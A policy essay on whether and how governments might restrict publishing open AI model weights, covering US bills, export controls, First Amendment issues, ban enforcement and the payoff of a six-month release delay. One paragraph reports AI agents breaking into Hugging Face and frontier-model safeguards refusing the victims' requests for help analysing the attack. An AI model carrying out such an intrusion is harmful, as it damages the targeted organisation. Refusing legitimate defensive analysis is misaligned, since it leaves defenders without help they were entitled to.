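Some bills might indirectly prohibit developers from publishing weights. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. If that duty continues after release, a developer could comply only by keeping its weights closed, because it cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

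None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte and is revising the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

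### Publishing on a schedule

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, would give antitrust protection to laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Publication would be the default, but an evaluator's finding could stop a release. American laboratories want Congress to grant this protection for cooperation against security threats, including distillation by Chinese companies.

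The proposal addresses a need among defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on frontier models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack. Its staff finished the analysis on their own servers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Businesses also cannot currently plan around American open releases, which are voluntary and irregular.

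Scheduled models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to harm the developer's intellectual property. The Institute admits that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow. No model would qualify if evaluators refused every one that scored above 70 on a hacking test and competing with Chinese models came to require a score of 75. The range appears to be wider than this, because Kimi K3 did well at ordinary coding but much worse at building exploits. A developer could aim for the same combination and filter dangerous biology out of the training data.

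The exchange is weaker as a safety rule than as a way to get more American models published. A laboratory that does not want antitrust protection need not seek an evaluation and may publish whatever it likes. A laboratory that has promised to release a model by a certain date has a reason to press its evaluators for a pass. Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models, whether American or foreign, but also opposes exempting them from duties to reduce risk. Its position would close the first of these two gaps.

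### Where export controls can act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage at which a few companies handle something that many people need. Advanced chips and unpublished weights have one, but published weights no longer do after thousands of people have downloaded them.

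Chip controls affect who can train the next large model and who can run current ones for many users. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Such a rule might slow a laboratory that wants to build a successor to K3, but it would hardly affect a criminal who needs one chip to run gpt-oss-120b.

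Controls on published weights would have to apply at the point of download. An article in Just Security argues that developers would have to verify each user's identity, which would destroy open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. To justify such controls, officials would need evidence that foreign recipients are the main danger and that those recipients could not get an equivalent model elsewhere. The second point is hard to show while Chinese companies publish strong models.

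In October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed controls on exporting certain AI technologies. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft's technical tests are training compute of 10^26 operations, a size of at least two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's ten best models on relevant leaderboards. The controls would not cover use through apps and APIs. This makes the draft almost the reverse of the American order against Fable 5, which restricted people who never received any weights.

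It is unclear whether a model would have to meet one of the tests or all of them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its training very probably took fewer than 10^26 operations, so it would be covered only if meeting one test is enough. A developer could also deliberately keep a model below two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, before the final rules, and that it is not yet clear what counts as exporting a model. Licensing a model to a foreign company plainly fits the draft's concept of an export, but offering it as a free download worldwide fits less obviously.

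### Free speech

In the United States, a law against publishing weights might conflict with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power over speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, an order that blocks publication before it happens, but refusing to let someone publish weights is only useful before they are published.

Lawyers disagree on whether model weights are speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people also use source code to express ideas to each other. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A Lawfare article argues instead that language models have a claim to be "pure speech",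 so a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test American courts apply. Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argues that a model's outputs are not well understood as communication between people, but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

A legislature can act before the courts decide whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. Those protections might resemble the ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case. The Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and that the ruling must come promptly.

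Anthropic's draft comes closest to this standard, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. Under the Senate draft, as Reuters described it, the government would refuse first and the company would have to sue. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary act first. Either would come closer to *Freedman* if a refusal lapsed unless a judge upheld it within a short time. The government would then need evidence it could show a judge within days, including classified test results, and could not rely on an unexplained letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

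### Whether a ban could work

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty (a country's control over the technology it depends on).

A government could most easily enforce a ban against a developer in its own territory before publication, when the developer is a known company and the only one with the files. The next easiest targets are sites that distribute models. They can remove a file, but the LLaMA leak showed that removal achieves little once copies have spread. Cloud companies can refuse to run a banned model, which matters for one as large as K3. To find the remaining copies, the government would have to search private servers for files that their owners can rename or fine-tune. Officials would therefore need to show that enforcing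 the ban against developers, distribution sites and perhaps cloud companies would keep the model from enough attackers to justify the loss to lawful users.

Concerns about sovereignty make foreign governments less likely to cooperate. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron of France warned at the G7 summit in June about American power to "turn off the switch". If Washington banned American open weights, foreign governments could choose between hosted American models, which Washington might cut off, and Chinese weights, which they could keep. Just Security argues that ending American open releases would probably not slow Chinese progress and would push other countries towards Chinese models.

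### What a six-month delay gains

A government might require domestic developers to wait six months before publishing the weights of a model with a dangerous ability. If a closed model first shows a dangerous hacking skill in April and open models follow four to seven months later, as the British AI Security Institute's estimate implies, defenders have until between August and November to prepare.

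Let a be the number of months after April at which the first domestic developer would publish an equivalent open model, f the number at which the first foreign developer does, and d the delay the rule adds. Without the rule, attackers get the weights after whichever of a and f is shorter. With it, they get them after the shorter of a + d and f. The rule therefore gains

G = min(a + d, f) − min(a, f)

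With d at six months, the results are as follows.

| Domestic release without the rule | First foreign release | When attackers get the weights under the rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | August | August | 4 months |
| April | November | October | 6 months |
| August | August | August | None |
| August | November | November | 3 months |
| October | August | August | None |

The rule delays the first open release of a model with a given ability by the full six months only when a domestic developer would otherwise have published at least six months before any foreign one. It causes no such delay when foreign developers publish first or at the same time, although domestic users still have to wait for a domestic model. In the third case, American companies would have no American open model with that ability until February.

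The lag is also getting shorter. The Manhattan Institute cites the British estimate for 2025 as six to ten months. If the lag fell to three months, even a domestic model ready in April would reach attackers only three months later under the rule than without it. Conversely, if Beijing's export controls kept Chinese developers from publishing until the following spring, the rule would gain six months in the first four cases.

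The formula assumes that foreign developers do not need American weights to make progress. If they would have fine-tuned or studied the American model, withholding the weights also increases f, and the gain is larger.

### Patches and pathogens

The extra months of delay help defenders only if they can use the dangerous ability before attackers can. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi argues that giving both sides the same model at the same time is bad, because attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. A delay should therefore come with early hosted access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing.

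At their early pace of roughly 50 repairs a month, open-source maintainers would have fixed about 200 of the 530 or so serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by August, and about 350 by November. The three months gained in the table's fourth case would therefore allow about 150 more repairs. If maintainers worked twice as fast, they would fix all 530 in a little over five months, and a longer delay would allow no further repairs to those flaws. These figures count repairs made by maintainers, but users still have to install them, and some old equipment can no longer receive updates.

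A software repair costs almost nothing to copy and closes the flaw on every machine that installs it, but biology has no equivalent. Anthropic points out that a released pathogen spreads from person to person and can evolve to evade countermeasures, and that surveillance systems, stockpiles and response capacity take years to build. If a country needed five years to prepare, a six-month delay would cover a tenth of that time. Software maintainers working at their early pace would need about ten months, so the same delay would cover more than half.

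Delaying the release of weights still has some value in biology. While the weights stay closed, fewer people are able to carry out a biological attack, so one is less likely. A government could also use the time to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. But most of the danger remains when the delay ends. A fixed date would therefore work less well for biology than a rule that keeps weights closed until particular defences exist or the developer has removed the dangerous knowledge from the training data.

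### Evidence for a refusal

Every rule in the table below except the Chinese one would need a test of the model with its safeguards removed, preferably after further training, because an attacker would use that version. The other evidence needed depends on each rule's trigger.

| Rule | Who can refuse | Treatment of open weights | Evidence needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's framework | Meta | Covers any release | The model significantly helps with a specified attack, and no safeguard that survives publication prevents this |
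| Senate draft | The government, subject to court challenge | Unknown | The model is unsafe, under a definition still to come |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | No known separate rule | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the damage or casualty limit |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | No known separate rule | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Manhattan Institute's exchange | Independent evaluators | Publication is the normal outcome | A failed risk evaluation |
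| China's draft | The export-control authorities | Covers transfers of weights, perhaps including publication | Compute, parameter count or leaderboard rank |
| Six-month delay | A regulator | Covers domestic publication only | No equivalent foreign model is likely soon, and defenders have work they can finish in time |

The government would have had a strong case for keeping Claude Mythos Preview's weights closed if Anthropic had planned to publish them in April 2026. It could have pointed to thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, a model that could find and exploit them, and maintainers who had not yet had time to respond. A judge could reasonably have called a billion dollars in damage foreseeable and imminent. The case against Kimi K3 in July would have been much harder to make. Its hacking results were much weaker, so officials would have needed evidence from a fine-tuned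 version, and neither Moonshot nor the two government institutes published any.

Officials would find an imminent biological risk even harder to prove. An attacker would need materials, laboratory skill and time. The only large public trial with novices tested models from mid-2025. If legislators want to allow refusal of publication on biological grounds, they will have to drop "imminent" or let a judge consider that a release is irreversible.
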